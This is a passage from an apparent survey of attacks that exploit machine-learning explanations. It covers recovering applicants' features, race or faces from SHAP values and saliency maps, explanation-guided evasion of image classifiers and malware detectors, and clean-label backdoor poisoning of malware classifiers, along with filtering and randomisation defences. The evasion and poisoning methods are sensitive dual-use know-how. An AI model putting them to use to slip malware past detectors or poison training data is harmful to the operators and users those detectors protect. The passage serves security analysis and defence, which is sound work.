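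### Recovering an applicant's features from SHAP values

Reducing overfitting helps protect the people in the training data but does little to protect users' inputs. The credit model has only four parameters and would hardly overfit, yet an attacker who knew the model could recover every one of an applicant's features from leaked SHAP values. Toma and Kikuchi showed that this recovery is exact for linear models in general.

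Other models require the attacker to learn how SHAP values depend on the features. Luo and colleagues (2022) did this with the explanation tools of Google, Microsoft and IBM. One of their attackers had records similar to the victims', obtained explanations for them, and trained a model to predict the records from the explanations. Another had no such data but still recovered most of the private features by using the tendency of a feature and its SHAP value to rise and fall together.

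To apply the idea by hand, the attacker sends many random applications and keeps those whose SHAP value for income nearly equals the victim's. If the incomes in those applications are all close to 50, the victim's is probably close to 50 too. In the credit model this works for every applicant, because each income produces a different SHAP value.

The attack would fail against a lender whose only rule is to refuse applicants earning less than $42,000. Every refused applicant has the same SHAP value, so the matching applications have incomes anywhere from $0 to $42,000, and the attacker learns only what the refusal already implied. The attacker can see from this wide spread that the average income isn't a reliable estimate. The attack would partly succeed against a model with many thresholds, because each SHAP value narrows the feature to a range.

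### Race and sex through proxies

An attacker may want only one sensitive fact about a person. Duddu and Boutet (2022), in *Inferring Sensitive Attributes from Model Explanations*, tried to infer race and sex from the explanations of neural networks for four tabular datasets. Their attacker has records from the same population whose race and sex are known, requests explanations for them, and trains a classifier to predict the attribute from the explanation.

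When the model uses race as a feature, the explanation contains a score for race, which an attacker can use directly to infer a person's race. On the COMPAS dataset, an attack on Integrated Gradients explanations inferred race with an F1 score of 1.00, compared with 0.69 for an attack on predictions alone. The F1 score, which has a maximum of 1, combines precision (the share of positive guesses that are right) and recall (the share of positive cases found).

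Operators often leave sensitive attributes such as race and sex out of a model's inputs, but the remaining features can still act as proxies. If most part-time workers in the attacker's data are women, an explanation that reveals an applicant's short working hours also suggests that the applicant is a woman. Duddu and Boutet conclude that leaving these attributes out does not protect them and that explanations reveal more than predictions do. Their F1 scores for models without race or sex support the first conclusion but not the second.

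| Dataset | Race, predictions | Race, Integrated Gradients | Sex, predictions | Sex, Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| COMPAS | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Law school admissions | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Credit card customers | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.72 |

Attacks using explanations did slightly better than attacks using predictions on two datasets, and the same or slightly worse on the other two. Giving the attacker both didn't help.

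Some of these scores may not reflect any leakage. An attacker who always gives the same answer has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the share of people for whom that answer is right. About 60% of the people in the credit card data are women, so always guessing "woman" gives an F1 score of 2 × 0.6 / 1.6 = 0.75. That equals the score for predictions and is higher than the score for explanations.

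A fair test would also compare the attack with inferring race or sex from the applicant's other features, which the attacker already knows in this setting because they choose the inputs. Duddu and Boutet argue that the model must have memorized something private, because each feature has almost no correlation with race or sex. But such features can reveal a great deal in combination, and the attacker could combine them without querying the model. The explanation becomes a real threat when the attacker has a leaked report but not the application behind it.

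### Rebuilding a face from a saliency map

Saliency maps can reveal a user's photograph. *Exploiting Explanations for Model Inversion Attacks* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) considers a hypothetical service that infers emotions from faces, for instance to monitor drivers or students. An attacker obtains a user's leaked prediction and saliency map and tries to reconstruct the face from them.

The attacker first sends their own face images to the service and keeps the predictions and explanation maps it returns. They then train a second network to turn each prediction and map back into the original image by minimizing the squared difference between the reconstructed and original pixels. To reconstruct a victim's image, they feed the victim's prediction and map to this network. Architectures that preserved the position of each pixel in the map gave the best reconstructions.

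Zhao and colleagues measured the harm by using a separate face classifier to identify the people in the reconstructed images. For the emotion service, maps raised the rate of correct identification by a factor of up to 33 over reconstruction from predictions alone. The factor is so large partly because a handful of emotion scores reveals almost nothing about whose face it is, while even a coarse 16-by-16 map adds 256 numbers that depend on the shape of the face. For a service that identified celebrities, the predictions already pointed to the person, and maps improved identification by a factor of 2.4.

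Plain gradients consistently leaked less than Grad-CAM maps, which leaked less than gradients multiplied by the input. The multiplied version contains the image itself. In a logistic model its entries are p(1 − p)wᵢxᵢ, so dividing each by the gradient, p(1 − p)wᵢ, gives the pixel's exact value. Grad-CAM combines the network's gradients with its response to the image, but averages away much of the detail. Services that provided a separate Grad-CAM map for every class leaked more than those that provided only one.

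The experiments favor the attacker in two ways. Zhao and colleagues chose shallow networks so that the Grad-CAM maps wouldn't be too small, and a deeper network would usually return a coarser map. In the identification tasks, the service can only identify people in its training data, so the attacker's collection probably included other photographs of the victims. Reconstruction got worse when the attacker trained on a different kind of image, although the maps still helped.

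The accuracy of the target model had no effect on the attack, but better explanation maps, which concentrated on the face instead of the background, gave more accurate reconstructions. An operator who improves explanations for honest users can therefore expect to make them more useful to someone who steals them.

Zhao and colleagues also attacked services that return no maps. The attacker trains their own model, computes its saliency maps, and teaches a network to guess the map from the service's prediction. A second network reconstructs the face from the prediction and the guessed map. This improved identification by a factor of up to 2.15 over the simpler attack. The guessed map can't contain anything about the victim that the prediction didn't, so the gain comes from training the attacker's network more effectively. Withholding maps would not prevent that part of the improvement, but it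 would deny the attacker details found only in the real map.

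## Using explanations to find inputs the model misclassifies

The attacks described so far take something from the operator or from people whose data the operator holds. In an evasion attack, the attacker instead tries to make the model give a wrong answer, such as labelling a photograph of a cat as a dog or letting a malicious program through. The altered input is called an adversarial example. The alteration must not change what the input really is, so the photograph must still look like the same cat and the program must still work.

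A counterfactual explanation can be close to an adversarial example. In the credit example, the refused applicant would have been accepted with a debt of 14 instead of 20. The applicant could follow this advice by paying off the difference, or evade the model by falsely reporting a debt of 14. Saliency maps don't supply such an input, but they can help an attacker find one by showing which parts of the input most affect the model's output.

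### Why evasion takes so many queries

An attacker who has the model's parameters can calculate the gradient of the correct class's probability, change the image slightly in the direction that lowers it, and repeat until the predicted class changes. An attacker who sees only predictions can estimate the gradient by changing one input value at a time. For a color photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, which has 150,528 values, each estimate takes 150,529 queries, and the gradient changes after every step.

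Attackers therefore test random directions. They move the image a small distance δ along a direction u_b, then the same distance the opposite way, and compare the two outputs. This gives the slope in that direction. They multiply the direction by its slope and average the results over B directions:

g̃ = (1/B) × Σ_b [f(x + δu_b) − f(x − δu_b)] / (2δ) × u_b

Suppose an image has only two pixels and the true gradient is (3, 4). The slope is 7 along (1, 1) and −1 along (1, −1). Multiplying each direction by its slope gives (7, 7) and (−1, 1), and their average is the true gradient, (3, 4).

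Two random directions reveal almost nothing about a real photograph, because each is nearly at right angles to the gradient. The cosine of the angle between two directions is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. For a random direction and a gradient with n entries, the cosine is typically about 1/√n, here 0.003. In a linear model, a step in such a direction changes the output by only 0.3% as much as an equally long step along the gradient.

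The search is even harder when the service returns only labels. The attacker then starts from an image that already has the wrong label and moves along the decision boundary toward the original image. Each query reveals only which side of the boundary a point is on. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025) reports that reaching a chosen class this way usually takes 10,000 to 50,000 queries.

### Adding the explanation to every direction

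Quan and colleagues use the saliency map to choose better directions. Their attacker scales the map e to length one and mixes it with a random vector u:

u_b = √λ × u + √(1 − λ) × e

With λ = 1 the search does not use the explanation, and with λ = 0 it tests only the direction of the explanation. Quan and colleagues set λ to 0.9.

An attacker who trusted the map completely could follow it without any search. Testing the slope along the map protects against errors in it. If the map points the wrong way, the slope is negative, which reverses the direction. If the map is unrelated to the gradient, the slope is close to zero, so the map contributes little to the estimate.

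To see what the attacker gains, write g for the true gradient and c for the cosine between g and e. For small δ, the slope along u_b is u_b·g, so the estimate is the average of (u_b·g)u_b. If each entry of u has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, the expected estimate is

λg + (1 − λ)(e·g)e

This differs from g unless e is parallel to it. The squared length of the difference, the squared bias, is

(1 − λ)² × (1 − c²) × |g|²

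Quan and colleagues obtain the same bias, but their formula for the variance leaves out a large term.

### The missing term in the variance

The total variance of one sample is the average of (u_b·g)²|u_b|² minus the squared length of the expected estimate. Expanding the product leaves five terms, given here as multiples of |g|²:

- λ²(n + 2), from the random part alone
- λ(1 − λ), from the slope along the random part and the length of the explanation
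- λ(1 − λ)nc², from the slope along the explanation and the length of the random part
- 4λ(1 − λ)c², from the mixed products
- (1 − λ)²c², from the explanation alone

The squared length of the expected estimate is λ² + 2λ(1 − λ)c² + (1 − λ)²c². Subtracting it and dividing by the number of samples gives

variance = (|g|²/B) × [λ²(n + 1) + λ(1 − λ) + λ(1 − λ)(n + 2)c²]

Quan and colleagues write 4λ(1 − λ)c² in place of the last two terms. Their derivation omits the contribution from the squared length of the random vector. This matters because the squared length is about n, which is over 150,000.

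Without an explanation, the bracketed term in the variance equals n + 1. At λ = 0.9, a perfect explanation reduces it by only 10%, while a useless one, at right angles to the gradient, reduces it by 19%. Quan and colleagues attribute the attacker's advantage to lower variance, but reductions of 10% to 19% can't account for a tenfold reduction in queries.

### Why alignment saves queries

The relative lengths of the two parts matter more. In the derivation above, u has a typical length of √n, or 388, while e has a length of one. At λ = 0.9, the explanation's part of the mixture is less than a thousandth as long as the random part, so it hardly affects the direction.

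The attacker could instead scale the random part to about length one. If the explanation is parallel to the gradient, a single mixed direction has a cosine with the gradient of about √0.1, or 0.32, compared with 0.003 without the explanation. The table shows roughly how the cosine between the estimate and the true gradient grows as the attacker averages more samples, each of which takes two queries.

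| Samples | No explanation | Explanation parallel to the gradient | Explanation with a cosine of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.003 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| 10 | 0.008 | 0.73 | 0.36 |
| 100 | 0.03 | 0.96 | 0.48 |
| 1,000 | 0.08 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

Without an explanation, an attacker needs about 17,000 samples for its gradient estimate to reach a cosine similarity of 0.32 with the true gradient. With an explanation parallel to the true gradient, it needs only one. Measured savings are much smaller because real explanations are seldom parallel to the gradient, and because an attacker can make progress with poor estimates, whose random errors partly cancel over many steps.

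The last column shows how an imperfect explanation limits the accuracy of the attacker's gradient estimate. With more samples, the estimate converges to the direction of the explanation instead of the gradient, so its cosine similarity with the gradient stops rising at 0.5. Sending more queries won't fix this if the attacker keeps the same mixture.

### Maps without signs and maps that aren't gradients

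If the service returns only absolute values, adding the map to every direction would push all the pixels the same way. Quan and colleagues use it to scale the random changes instead:

u_b = √λ × u + √(1 − λ) × |e| ⊙ u

The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication of the two vectors. Important pixels get larger random changes, and the queries determine the signs. The attacker has to scale up the map's values first for this to have much effect, because a vector of length one with 150,528 entries typically has values around 0.003.

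The benefit depends on how concentrated the gradient is. If only 1,000 of the 150,528 values mattered, and those mattered equally, changing only those values would raise the typical cosine from 0.003 to 0.03. If all the values mattered equally, the map would not help.

Other maps have signs but differ too much from the gradient to serve as a search direction. Examples include Grad-CAM and Guided Backprop, which removes negative signals as it traces a prediction back through the network. For these, Quan and colleagues train a surrogate to match the target's predictions and explanations, then use the surrogate's gradient to guide the search. The attacker must know which explanation method the service uses. Quan and colleagues couldn't use this approach with LIME because they had no way to differentiate its explanation with respect to the surrogate's parameters.

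### Results on ImageNet

Quan and colleagues tested attacks on ResNet-50, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. They used 100 images that ResNet-50 classified correctly, and every explanation came from ResNet-50 itself. They compared each attack with one that used only predictions.

In one setting, the service returned probabilities, and the attacker had to change the predicted class to any other with a change to the input of length at most 1.25. In the other, the service returned only the top label, and the attacker had to make the model predict a chosen class with a change of length at most 12.5. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, these limits allow average changes of about 0.003 and 0.03 per value.

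Adding gradients, SmoothGrad or Integrated Gradients directly to the search reduced the number of queries by a factor of about ten, whether the service returned probabilities or labels. Absolute values of the same maps reduced it by a factor of three to five with probabilities and two with labels. LIME helped little. Grad-CAM and Guided Backprop made the attack worse when added directly, but when used through a surrogate they reduced queries by a factor of two to three if the service returned probabilities.

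The percentages of successful attacks show that these factors hold only over part of the range.

| Explanation and use | Probabilities, 1,000 queries | Probabilities, 8,000 | Labels, 1,000 | Labels, 8,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.7 | 20.0 | 1.7 | 18.6 |
| Gradient, added directly | 76.7 | 83.3 | 61.0 | 100 |
| SmoothGrad, added directly | 26.7 | 26.7 | 68.8 | 98.3 |
| Integrated Gradients, added directly | 23.3 | 23.3 | 23.8 | 76.3 |
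| Gradient, absolute values | 10.0 | 46.7 | 1.7 | 55.9 |
| SmoothGrad, absolute values | 17.7 | 48.6 | 1.7 | 32.2 |
| SmoothGrad, through a surrogate | 60.0 | 66.7 | 5.1 | 54.2 |

When the attacker had access to probabilities, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients helped early on and then stopped helping. After 8,000 queries, using Integrated Gradients was only 3.3 points better than using no explanation. An imperfectly aligned explanation should produce this plateau. Even the plain gradient leveled off, perhaps because the service explained the raw class score while the attacker was trying to lower the probability.

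After 8,000 queries, SmoothGrad helped the attacker more when the attacker ignored its signs. Scaling still lets the attacker search in every direction, so more queries continue to improve the estimate. Hiding the signs therefore mainly delays attackers rather than stopping them. It works best against attackers who see only labels and can send few queries. After 1,000 queries, these attackers had gained no advantage from absolute values.

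SmoothGrad showed no such plateau in the label-only setting, probably because the limit was larger. In a linear model, an attacker has to move twice as far along a direction whose cosine with the gradient is 0.5 as along the gradient itself to get the same effect. A limit of 12.5 leaves room for that, while 1.25 may not.

The test may also have used fewer than 100 images. Most of the success rates with probabilities are multiples of 1/30, and most of those with labels are multiples of 1/59, which suggests that they come from about 30 and 59 images. If so, the final lead of Integrated Gradients in the first setting, 3.3 points, would amount to one image. The gains from plain gradients are far too large to be chance, but the smaller differences in the table are weak evidence.

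### What attackers can do without the operator's maps

Oksuz and colleagues exclude ordinary adversarial examples from their survey, but their measure of marginal leakage also applies to them. In a fair comparison, the attacker without explanations would use the best attack possible with predictions alone, which is better than random search.

Quan and colleagues tested QEBA, an earlier label-only attack that chooses its directions using gradients from five models of the attacker's own. After 8,000 queries it had succeeded on 39% of images, compared with 18.6% for random search and 32.2% for the absolute values of SmoothGrad. Attacks that directly added any of the three gradient-like maps succeeded far more often. Hiding the signs of SmoothGrad therefore does little to hinder an attacker who has good models of their own, but a signed map would still help that attacker a great deal.

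A better starting point can also save queries. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* uses a public model to create a pattern that pushes images toward a chosen class, then gives that pattern to a label-only attack as its first guess. Against a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, this cut the average number of queries from 10,522 to 2,350, and half of the attacks succeeded within 12. The attacker achieved this saving without any explanation from the target. The figures aren't directly comparable with those from Quan and colleagues, because the two studies set different limits on how much the attacker can change an image.

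*How stealthy is stealthy?* (Panebianco, D'Onghia and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack called ECLIPSE. The attacker computes a Grad-CAM saliency map on a local model trained for the same task and uses it to choose which pixels to test on the remote model. ECLIPSE measures the slope for a sample of those pixels, blurs the results so that neighboring pixels get similar values, and keeps a change if it raises the remote model's confidence in the wrong class.

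The map can transfer because two accurate classifiers tend to rely on the same part of an image of, for example, a cat. Two older attacks that use only confidence scores, SimBA-DCT and the Square Attack, needed fewer queries than ECLIPSE, although the Square Attack failed on 13 of 150 images. Panebianco and colleagues present ECLIPSE as a compromise between using few queries and making changes that are hard to notice or remove.

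### Choosing which features of a program to change

An explanation can help an attacker avoid wasted changes when trying to evade a malware detector. In *Explanation-Guided Diagnosis of Machine Learning Evasion Attacks*, Amich and Eshete (2021) altered inputs without guidance until the model changed its answer, then used LIME or SHAP to see which changes had helped. On average, 36% of the altered features still counted toward the original class.

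One explanation-guided attack changes only the features that the explanation marks as supporting the correct answer. For malware, one such feature might be the absence of a system call that harmless programs usually make. The attacker knows which features the model uses but not its parameters, and derives the explanations from the model's predictions.

The table shows the percentage of inputs that each model still classified correctly after the attack. CuckooTrace records what programs do when they run, and EMBER describes their files without running them.

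| Dataset | Model | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| CuckooTrace | Neural network | 6.1 | 0 |
| CuckooTrace | Logistic regression | 21.8 | 0 |
| CuckooTrace | Random forest | 18.6 | 0 |
| CuckooTrace | Decision tree | 7.8 | 1.4 |
| CuckooTrace | Extra trees | 16.3 | 0 |
| EMBER | Boosted trees | 56.1 | 27.2 |
| EMBER | Neural network | 12.1 | 11.7 |
| MNIST | Convolutional network | 33.1 | 24.7 |

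Guidance lowered accuracy by 13.4 points on average. The drop was largest for the boosted trees on EMBER and almost zero for the neural network on the same data. Amich and Eshete suggest that evasion was nearly complete on CuckooTrace because its features are binary, so a single change reverses each one.

These results measure how often the attack worked, not how many queries it took. LIME and SHAP both need many predictions for each explanation, so the guided attacker may have made many more queries. The gain also isn't evidence that an explanation endpoint leaks information, because the attacker didn't use one.

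The explanations were unreliable for some models. After the guided attack, the random forest misclassified every altered program, yet LIME still marked 51% of the changes as supporting the original classification. Amich and Eshete attribute such errors partly to LIME's linear approximation, which fits a random forest poorly. They also found that SHAP values varied by about 1% between runs on the same image.

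In the malware experiments, Amich and Eshete altered lists of features, allowing only additions to the behavior records and keeping the file features within valid ranges. They did not build programs with the altered features or check that such programs would run, so the results show a weakness in the classifiers but do not show how often an attacker could exploit it with working malware.

### Explanations computed with full access to the model

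In three studies from 2026, the attacker has access to the model itself. The studies show that explanations can identify weak points, but they do not show how much an attacker without that access would gain from an explanation endpoint.

In *When Explanations Help Attackers*, Mangiacapre, Nascita and colleagues (2026) attacked a network intrusion detector that reads six fields from each of the first ten packets in a connection, 60 values in all. They computed SHAP values for 100 malicious connections and found that the detector relied most on the fourth packet's time-to-live field, which limits how many more network devices the packet can pass through. Changing only this field made the detector accept 94 of 100 other malicious connections.

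In the comparison, an attacker who tried up to three random fields, one at a time, succeeded on 54% of connections. About 18 of the 60 fields worked at least some of the time, so three random choices would often include one of them, and the 54% mostly reflects how many weak fields the detector has. An attacker could remember which fields had worked and try those first on the next connection. In the random attack, changing the time-to-live field in packets two to five worked every time it was tried, so a few trials could have revealed much the same weakness without SHAP.

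The weakness may also be specific to the data. Most harmless connections in the test network had the same time-to-live value in their fourth packet, and no malicious connection had that value. The detector had probably learned how the researchers configured their machines as well as how attacks behave. SHAP would be just as useful to an operator trying to find and remove such a shortcut.

*Adversarial Evasion Attacks on Computer Vision using SHAP Values* (Mollard, Becker and Röhrbein, 2026) compares an attack based on SHAP values with one based on gradients. The SHAP attack picks pixels with large absolute SHAP values, then darkens the bright ones and brightens the dark ones in proportion to those values. The gradient attack uses only the sign of each pixel's gradient and recalculates it over several steps. The table shows the percentage of images each attack made the model misclassify.

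| Images | Gradient signs | SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Animal faces | 52 | 73 |
| Cats and dogs | 98 | 89 |
| MNIST | 34 | 60 |
| Human faces | 69 | 98 |

The SHAP attack beat the gradient attack on three of the four datasets. Mollard and colleagues argue that gradients can become uninformative when a model is very certain, while SHAP values still show which pixels matter. But they chose the strength of each attack by eye, so the changes may not have been equally large. The gradient attack also looks weak for the size of the changes it was allowed. On the animal faces, it could change pixels by up to 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is usually more than enough to fool an undefended classifier. An attacker with full access could avoid vanishing gradients by computing them from the raw class scores instead of the probabilities.

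In *Explainability-Guided Adversarial Attacks on Transformer-Based Malware Detectors using Control Flow Graphs*, Wheeler, Aryal and Gupta (2026) used Integrated Gradients to attack a detector that takes a program as a sequence of function names. The attack replaces every name that contributes to a malicious classification with an invented one, then repeats the process if the detector still classifies the program as malicious.

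Wheeler and colleagues report that the attack succeeded close to 100% of the time against a detector trained on a small dataset and about 94% of the time against one trained on a larger dataset. These figures exclude programs in which no function name counted toward the malicious verdict, which left the attack nothing to replace. With those programs included, average success was 88% to 91% on the small dataset and 62% to 70% on the large one. They didn't compare the attack with replacing names at random, so the results don't show how much the explanations contributed. They also changed the sequences without rebuilding the programs.

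### Evasion against defended models

The attack succeeded less often on the larger dataset, which suggests that more training data can make a detector harder to evade, at least by this method. The detector's accuracy on ordinary programs was about the same with the small dataset (95.4%) and the large one (94.7%), so an operator who checked only accuracy would have missed the difference in how easily it could be evaded.

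Panebianco and colleagues tested the attacks against JPEG compression, which many services apply to uploaded images and which can erase small changes. After compression, the model's confidence in the wrong class fell by less than 0.3 for 89% of ECLIPSE's images, compared with 27% of the Square Attack's and under 5% of SimBA-DCT's. It fell by less than 0.05 for only 19% of ECLIPSE's images and 15% of the Square Attack's.

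The other obstacle was a detector that checked an image's frequencies for unusual patterns. It separated the Square Attack's images from ordinary ones with an AUC of 0.96, but its AUC for ECLIPSE's images was 0.50, no better than guessing. Panebianco and colleagues think ECLIPSE resists compression because blurring makes its changes coarser, so these results don't clearly show that the Grad-CAM map helps against defenses.

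Neither test involved a model trained to resist adversarial examples. Mangiacapre and colleagues leave such training for future work and ask whether it would change which features are vulnerable. In principle, the training could force an attacker to make larger changes without hiding their direction. An accurate gradient map from a more robust model could still save queries, even if fewer attacks succeeded within the allowed limit.

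## Using explanations to choose a backdoor for the training data

An attacker who can contribute training data can plant a backdoor, which teaches the model to be fooled by a pattern of feature values the attacker chooses, called a trigger. This spares the attacker from having to find a change that already fools the model, as evading a fixed model requires. The backdoor hardly affects predictions for inputs without the trigger. Explanations can help the attacker choose a trigger because they show which features the model relies on, and a trigger placed in those features has more influence.

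### Why a malware detector learns from strangers' files

*Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* (Severi, Meyer and colleagues, 2020) studies malware detectors that classify files without running them. Security companies train these detectors on tens to hundreds of millions of programs, too many to inspect by hand. Many of the programs come from platforms where anyone can submit a file. The platform runs several antivirus engines on each file, and their verdicts determine its label.

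The attacker controls the file but not its label, so they submit harmless programs that carry the trigger. The antivirus engines correctly label these programs harmless, so an analyst who checks one will find nothing wrong with the program or its label.

The attack works by repeating the trigger across many harmless training samples. The EMBER dataset of Windows programs has 600,000 labeled training samples, half of them harmless. Poisoning 1% of the data means putting the trigger in 6,000 harmless programs. If no malware in the data has the same pattern, the model is trained on the trigger only in programs labeled "harmless". The attacker later adds the trigger to malware so that the model will label it harmless too.

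### What the SHAP values are for

In a malware detector, a positive SHAP value means that a feature pushed the prediction toward "malware", and a negative one means that it pushed the prediction toward "harmless". The attacker adds up each feature's values over many programs. Suppose feature A has SHAP values of −2, −1 and −3 in three programs, and feature B has 4, −4 and 0. The total for A is −6, so A usually pushes predictions toward "harmless". The total for B is 0, but its absolute values add up to 8, so B strongly affects predictions, but the direction depends on the program.

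Severi and colleagues used these totals in two attacks. The aggressive attack uses values for which the model has little evidence, so that a few thousand poisoned samples can determine how the model treats them. Its triggers look unlike any real program. The stealthy attack uses combinations of values that occur together in harmless programs, which makes the poisoned samples harder to detect but usually weakens the backdoor.

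### How often the attack worked

Severi and colleagues took malware that the clean model had detected, added the trigger, and measured how much of it the poisoned model accepted. Besides EMBER, they used Contagio (10,000 PDF files) and Drebin (about 129,000 Android apps).

| Data and model | Features the attacker could use | Poisoned share of training data | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| EMBER, boosted trees | Any (8 in the trigger) | 1% | Over 97% |
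| EMBER, neural network | Any (32 in the trigger) | 1% | 95% |
| EMBER, boosted trees | 17 editable ones | 1% | 41–44% |
| EMBER, boosted trees, stealthy attack | 17 editable ones | 1% | 17% |
| Contagio, random forest | 30 editable ones | 1.5% | 79% |
| Drebin, linear model | 30 editable ones | 2% | 57% |

The results in the first two rows assume that the attacker can set any of EMBER's 2,351 features. Severi and colleagues found only 17 that they could reliably change in real Windows files, and limiting the attack to those cut its success by more than half. The attack remained practical, though, because every harmless program they successfully altered kept its label, and 61% to 66% of the altered malware still worked.

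An operator who tested the poisoned models on ordinary files would have noticed little. For the boosted trees with no limit on features, accuracy changed by less than 0.1% on average.

### What the attacker could learn without the operator's explanations

None of these attackers used an explanation endpoint. In the worst-case tests, the attacker had the model and all its training data and computed the SHAP values directly. Severi and colleagues also tested attackers with less access, which gives a rough idea of how much a deployed service's explanations could help an attacker.

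One attacker had a fifth of the training data and took the SHAP values from a model trained on that fifth. The attack's success changed by only about 4 points. Another attacker used a neural network as a substitute for the boosted trees. At a 1% poisoning rate, this attack still lowered detection of malware with the trigger by about 82%. The Drebin attack in the table also used a substitute. All of these attackers knew which features the target used.

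An attacker who used the 17 editable features and computed SHAP values from the boosted trees' predictions alone succeeded 55% of the time. Severi and colleagues call this attack slightly weaker than one with direct access to the model, but the comparable direct-access attack in their defense tests succeeded only 44% of the time. An attacker with a substitute model succeeded 45% of the time on average. These differences don't show that more exact explanations make a better backdoor.

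One reason may be that the triggers in these tests appear to have filled all 17 editable features, so SHAP could influence only their values. One aggressive attack didn't use SHAP for the values either. It chose rare values and succeeded 41% of the time. Utomo, Okamoto and colleagues (2026), in *Trigger Value Selection in Clean-Label Malware Backdoors*, compared the same two ways of choosing values with the features held fixed. In their most successful tests, the results with and without SHAP were within a point of each other.

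An attacker seems to need some idea of which features matter. Severi, Kratkiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Model-agnostic clean-label backdoor mitigation in cybersecurity environments*, say that triggers built on irrelevant features usually fail. But they describe attacks on network-traffic classifiers in which the attacker ranks features with their own decision tree. *Poisoning Network Flow Classifiers* (2023) reports that attacks of this kind can work when as little as 0.1% of the data is poisoned. Xin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RAMP*, used prediction scores, without explanations, to strengthen a backdoor against detectors that read raw bytes.

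An explanation endpoint would therefore be most useful to an attacker who knows the features but lacks the data to train a substitute model. It would also save the attacker the many queries needed to compute SHAP values from predictions.

### Filtering the training data

Severi and colleagues tested three ways of removing poisoned samples before training. Isolation Forest flags samples that are easy to separate from the rest. HDBSCAN groups similar samples and removes suspicious ones based on how tightly they cluster. Spectral signatures score each sample along the direction in which the data vary most, then remove the highest-scoring 15%. The table gives the attack's success against boosted trees with the 17 editable features and 1% poisoning.

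| Attack | No defense | Isolation Forest | HDBSCAN | Spectral signatures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive, rare values | 40.7% | 0.8% | 25.8% | 28.8% |
| Aggressive, values chosen with SHAP | 44.2% | 0.8% | 29.5% | 33.2% |
| Stealthy | 16.8% | 16.3% | 15.7% | 20.7% |

Isolation Forest removed all 6,000 poisoned samples from both aggressive attacks, along with about 11,000 harmless ones. It succeeded only because the researchers ran it on the 32 most important features. On the full set of features it found about 1% of the poisoned samples, so a feature ranking can help the operator as well as the attacker. HDBSCAN discarded over 90,000 harmless programs and still missed many poisoned ones.

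Isolation Forest found only 204 of the 6,000 poisoned samples in the stealthy attack. That attack had a low success rate in 2020, but Utomo and colleagues' later results are less reassuring. They repeated the attacks on EMBER data from 2018 and 2024, again with 1% poisoning and boosted trees. They put the triggers either in random harmless programs or in harmless programs that resembled malware, an idea from the 2025 paper *Not All Benignware Are Alike*.

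| Data and attack | Success, random programs | Success, malware-like programs | Poisoned samples found, malware-like programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018, aggressive with SHAP | 69.7% | 98.9% | 99.7% |
| 2018, stealthy | 46.9% | 86.9% | 0% |
| 2024, aggressive with SHAP | 15.4% | 99.0% | 100% |
| 2024, stealthy | 7.2% | 72.3% | 2.6% |

The original method, which poisons random programs, works poorly on the 2024 data. When the attacker poisons malware-like programs instead, even the stealthy attack usually succeeds, and Isolation Forest detects almost none of the poisoned samples. One of the new variants that Utomo and colleagues tested did even better on the 2024 data, with 98.9% success and about 10% of its samples detected. They altered lists of features rather than building working programs, so an attacker might achieve less in practice.

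In a 2024 paper, Severi and colleagues propose a more elaborate filter. The operator groups the samples labeled harmless by their most important features and assumes that the largest group is clean. They then train a model on that group and the malware, add the groups that the model already classifies well, and retrain. Poisoned samples tend to form small groups that the model classifies badly, so they are among the last left to add, and the operator can discard them.

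In tests on a tenth of the EMBER training data, one version of this filter cut the stealthy attack's success rate from 49% to 1.5% when 4% of the data was poisoned. It also cut the aggressive attacks' success rate from 34% to 6.5% when 1% was poisoned. But the filtered models raised more false alarms, flagging 2.0% to 2.4% of harmless files, compared with 1.7% to 1.8% when the operator kept the suspicious samples and overwrote their important features. Overwriting was still a poor defense, and at 1% poisoning it raised the stealthy attack's success rate from 9% to 36%.

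Severi and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could break up the groups by spreading the trigger over both important and unimportant features, though this would probably make the attack less successful. Utomo and colleagues did not test this filter, so we don't know whether it stops their stronger attacks.

### Hiding the most important features

*XRand* (Nguyen, Lai and colleagues, 2022) protects the explanations instead of the training data. The setting is a cloud service that returns a SHAP explanation with each verdict and also trains on files from its users. An attacker could request many explanations, add them up and rank the features by how strongly they point toward "harmless". To prevent this, XRand falsifies the top of that ranking.

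The operator first ranks the features using its own data. It then randomly either keeps each of the top k features in place or swaps it with one of the next τ features. Swaps that would make the explanations less accurate are less likely. When a user requests an explanation, the service adjusts the SHAP values to fit the altered ranking while keeping the explanation as close as possible to the model's behavior. The operator makes the random choices only once, so an attacker can't average them out by repeating requests.

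The guarantee is a form of local differential privacy, which limits how much a randomized output can reveal about the value behind it. For any two possible explanations w and w′ and any output z,

P(z | w) ≤ e^ε × P(z | w′)

A smaller ε, called the privacy budget, gives stronger protection. XRand divides the budget among the top k features. If each gets an equal share and all swaps are equally costly, the formulas in the paper simplify to

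P(feature stays) = e^(ε/k) / (e^(ε/k) + τ)

P(feature swaps with a particular other one) = 1 / (e^(ε/k) + τ)

The first probability is e^(ε/k) times the second, the most that the feature's share of the budget allows. Nguyen and colleagues set τ to 50. With k = 10 and ε = 1, a top feature stays in place 2.2% of the time and swaps with each of the 50 others 2.0% of the time, so its published position gives almost no information about whether it belongs in the top ten. With ε = 10, it still stays in place only 5.2% of the time.

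In the main test, which used boosted trees, EMBER data and 1% poisoning, XRand with ε = 1 reduced the attack's success rate from 77.8% to 10.2%. With ε = 10, the success rate was 5.3% against a neural network on EMBER, 9.6% on Contagio and 7% on Drebin.

Nguyen and colleagues also derive limits on how much poisoning, or how large a trigger, a model can withstand without changing its prediction. These proofs require an ensemble of models or noise in the model's inputs, so an operator who only randomizes the explanations isn't covered by them.

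### What XRand costs and what it leaves exposed

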